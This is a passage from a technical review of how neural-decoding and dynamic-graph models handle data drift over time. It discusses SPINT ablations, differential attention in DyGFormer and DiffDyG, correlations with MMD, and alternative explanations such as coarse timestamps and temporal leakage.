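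The LSTM without new data did very badly on later days, but this is weak evidence against recurrence because the LSTM was trained on a single day. So was the linear filter, while SPINT was trained on all the training days. Le and colleagues found that SPINT did better on later days when it was trained on more days.

### What the SPINT ablations show

The ablations avoid this problem because they compare versions of the same Transformer trained on the same days. One version replaced the identities with ordinary fixed position codes, and another had no codes at all. Both did worse than SPINT on later days. Removing dynamic channel dropout also made the scores worse.

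The model needed a way to recognise units regardless of their place in the list. Attention alone was not enough, because the version with fixed position codes also had it. Without codes, the model ignored the order of the units but could not distinguish them.

The published ablations cover only later days. Fixed codes would probably work well on the training days and, if so, the identities would reduce decay. Removing all codes would probably hurt performance on any day. Scores from the training days would test both predictions.

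*Stable Neural Decoding Across Sessions via Task-Conditioned Latent Alignment for Brain-Machine Interfaces* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) also supports the idea that much of the drift occurs where the recordings enter the model. The researchers assumed that the recorded neurons change but the underlying patterns of activity related to movement are fairly stable. For each new session, they refitted only the layers that connect the model to the recorded neurons and left the rest unchanged, including the part that predicts movement. This often worked, but the predictions were still far from fully accurate. Over 1,356 pairs of sessions, each pair from a single animal, the average R² was 0.371, and it fell below zero in 6.8% of pairs.

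Identifying units by their activity does not suit every recording. In *NeuroLens*, Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a similar method for mouse recordings in which software had separated individual neurons. But in their recordings of human speech attempts, each channel mixed the activity of several nearby neurons, so identities based on activity could make the channels harder to tell apart and cause training to fail. For these data, they used an MLP with fixed channels and adjusted its layers for each day. A channel's position can still be useful if it has not changed much.

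### Attention in interaction networks

An interaction network records who interacted with whom and when, such as which countries voted the same way at the United Nations each year. A model receives the histories of two members and predicts whether they will interact at a given time. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Dispersion in Dynamic Graph Transformers*, studied three Transformers for this task: DyGFormer, TIDFormer and TCL. They trained the models on the first 70% of each of nine datasets and tested them on the last 15%. They measured performance by average precision, on which random guessing would score about 50% if half the tested pairs interact.

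To measure drift, they used a trained DyGFormer to turn the interactions in both periods into lists of numbers, then calculated the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = average similarity within the training period + average similarity within the test period − 2 × average similarity between the periods

If the average similarity is 0.9 within each period and 0.8 between them, MMD² is 0.9 + 0.9 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.2, so the MMD is about 0.45. Across the nine datasets, the Transformers tended to do worse when the data had shifted more. The correlation between MMD and average precision was between −0.81 and −0.93, depending on the model and on whether the test included new members.

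Zhang and colleagues attribute this to attention that is spread too thinly. Suppose only one of the 21 interactions in a history is useful. If its attention score is 4 higher than each of the others', it gets 73% of the weight after softmax. If drift shrinks that difference to 1, it gets only 12%, and the other 20 interactions get the remaining 88%.

In support of this account, the researchers labeled as "critical" the members of each history that had several connections to others in that history or took part in repeated interactions. Hiding these members lowered DyGFormer's score on the US Senate dataset from 71.1% to 57.4%, while hiding an equal number of random members lowered it to 61.6%. The critical members therefore carried more information than random ones, but the model did poorly even with access to them.

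The proposed fix is differential attention, which Ye, Dong and colleagues originally developed for language models. It computes two sets of attention weights, A₁ and A₂, and subtracts one from the other:

output = (A₁ − λA₂)V

V contains the information from each interaction, and λ is a learned number. In the example, suppose A₁ gives the useful interaction 12% and each of the others 4.4%, while A₂ gives all 21 about 4.8%. With λ = 0.9, subtraction leaves 7.7 points for the useful interaction and about 0.1 for each of the others. The useful interaction has 77% of the remaining weight.

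Replacing only the attention mechanism raised DyGFormer's score by 11.0 points on the US Senate data, 24.3 on UN trade and 26.4 on UN votes. TIDFormer gained 9.7, 23.3 and 13.4 points on the same datasets. TCL gained less, with an average of 2.9 points across all nine datasets. The researchers also built a new Transformer, DiffDyG, around differential attention. Replacing its differential attention with ordinary attention lowered its average score by 10.5 points, while removing either of two other components lowered it by less than 2 points.

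### Is drift the reason?

These swaps are good evidence that the type of attention matters on these datasets, but weaker evidence that drift is the reason, since the datasets differ in many other ways. The last column of the table below shows how much DiffDyG gains from differential attention.

| Dataset | MMD | Distinct times | DyGFormer | GraphMixer (no attention) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
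| Reddit posts | 0.257 | 669,065 | 98.8% | 97.3% | 0.6 |
| Wikipedia edits | 0.271 | 152,757 | 98.8% | 97.3% | 0.6 |
| Student messages | 0.340 | 58,911 | 95.5% | 93.3% | 1.6 |
| Online courses | 0.355 | 345,600 | 86.5% | 82.8% | 8.4 |
| Canadian parliament | 0.372 | 14 | 97.4% | 77.0% | 2.2 |
| Enron emails | 0.457 | 22,632 | 91.3% | 82.3% | 5.9 |
| UN trade | 0.476 | 32 | 66.5% | 62.6% | 30.9 |
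| US Senate | 0.697 | 12 | 71.1% | 70.7% | 13.0 |
| UN votes | 0.752 | 72 | 55.6% | 52.1% | 31.5 |

Models without attention show the same pattern. In a new calculation from the published scores, the correlation with MMD is −0.87 for GraphMixer and −0.88 for RepeatMixer, both built from MLPs. The correlation therefore cannot show that attention is the weak point. Some datasets may be hard for almost every model.

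Drift does not fully explain which datasets are hard, either. The Enron emails and UN trade data have almost the same MMD, but DyGFormer scored 91.3% on the emails and 66.5% on the trade data. One difference is that the emails have precise times, while the trade data have only a year. The three datasets with the highest MMD all have coarse dates and at most 255 members.

Coarse dates could also cause problems. DiffDyG receives each member's 20 most recent contacts. On the UN datasets, a country has more than 60 contacts a year on average, all with the same date, so the choice of the 20 "most recent" is largely arbitrary. A model that is better at picking out the useful contacts might do better even if nothing had changed over time. But yearly dates are not always a problem, since DyGFormer did very well on the Canadian parliament dataset.

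The measurements of attention also give mixed support to the diagnosis. Zhang and colleagues measured the spread of attention by its entropy, which is zero when all the weight is on one interaction and highest when every interaction has equal weight. If drift spreads attention out, entropy should be higher on datasets that shifted more. With ordinary attention, it was 2.9 on the US Senate data and 3.2 on UN votes, but 3.8 on Reddit, which shifted least. Across all nine datasets, the correlation between entropy and MMD is −0.64, the opposite of what the diagnosis predicts. This is not a clean test, because the histories may differ in length, which can also affect entropy.

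Differential attention lowered entropy on every dataset, but the largest drop was on the online courses, where the shift was moderate. On the two UN datasets, it also raised the share of attention on the critical members, from 74% to 97% for trade and from 83% to 98% for votes. On the US Senate data, that share barely changed (77.7% to 78.0%), although the model's score rose by 13 points. Something other than attention to critical members must explain most of that gain.

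The size of the improvement also depends on the false pairs in the test. With random false pairs, DiffDyG scored 99.0% on UN trade. With false pairs that had interacted before, it scored 78.5%, below the 81.3% of EdgeBank, which only checks whether it has stored an earlier interaction between the pair.

With yearly data, information from the year being predicted can also leak into the input. *Temporal Leakage Distorts the TGB Node Affinity Leaderboard* (2026) reports this problem in a different benchmark, whose trade dataset gives all interactions in a period the same timestamp. Such leaks can bias comparisons between architectures, because some designs can exploit them better than others. Zhang and colleagues define a history as interactions strictly before the prediction time, which rules out this leak if the code follows the definition.

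A better test of the role of drift would stay within one dataset. Researchers could train models with each kind of attention on UN votes up to 1980, then test them on held-out votes from the training years and on votes from each later decade. If drift spreads attention out, the advantage of differential attention should grow as the test votes get further from the training years. If the advantage is already as large on the held-out votes from the training years, differential attention is better suited to this kind of data but no more robust to drift.

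### Does a bias help when it matches what drifts?

One explanation for these results is that a built-in assumption helps when it stops a model from relying on something that changes, while letting it use what stays the same. SPINT is the best evidence for this. The researchers knew that units change between days, built a model that does not rely on their order, and found that putting fixed position codes back made it worse on later days. The traffic forecaster STID may be an example of the reverse, since it stored fixed numbers for each sensor and did much worse a year later.

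The match can also come from the training data. Sussillo and colleagues tested their network with its most informative electrodes switched off. Randomly changing the spike counts during training made the network more robust to this, but adding more days of recordings helped little, since the earlier recordings contained no such failure. More recordings helped most against ordinary day-to-day changes. The architecture was the same in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference.

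The attention results fit the idea less well. Differential attention makes a model focus more sharply, which does not correspond to any particular change in how countries trade or vote. The connection to drift came from looking at which datasets had low scores. Holzinger and Colletti's explanation for the school portraits, that sharp cues date fastest, implies instead that a sharp focus is a weakness. Both explanations could be true of their own data, but researchers who identify the relevant change only after seeing the scores can find a match for almost any result.

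A stricter test would check a prediction made in advance. For example, SPINT's advantage over a Transformer with fixed position codes should be large when electrodes pick up different neurons, and small when the same neurons stay on the same channels but the person starts making different movements.
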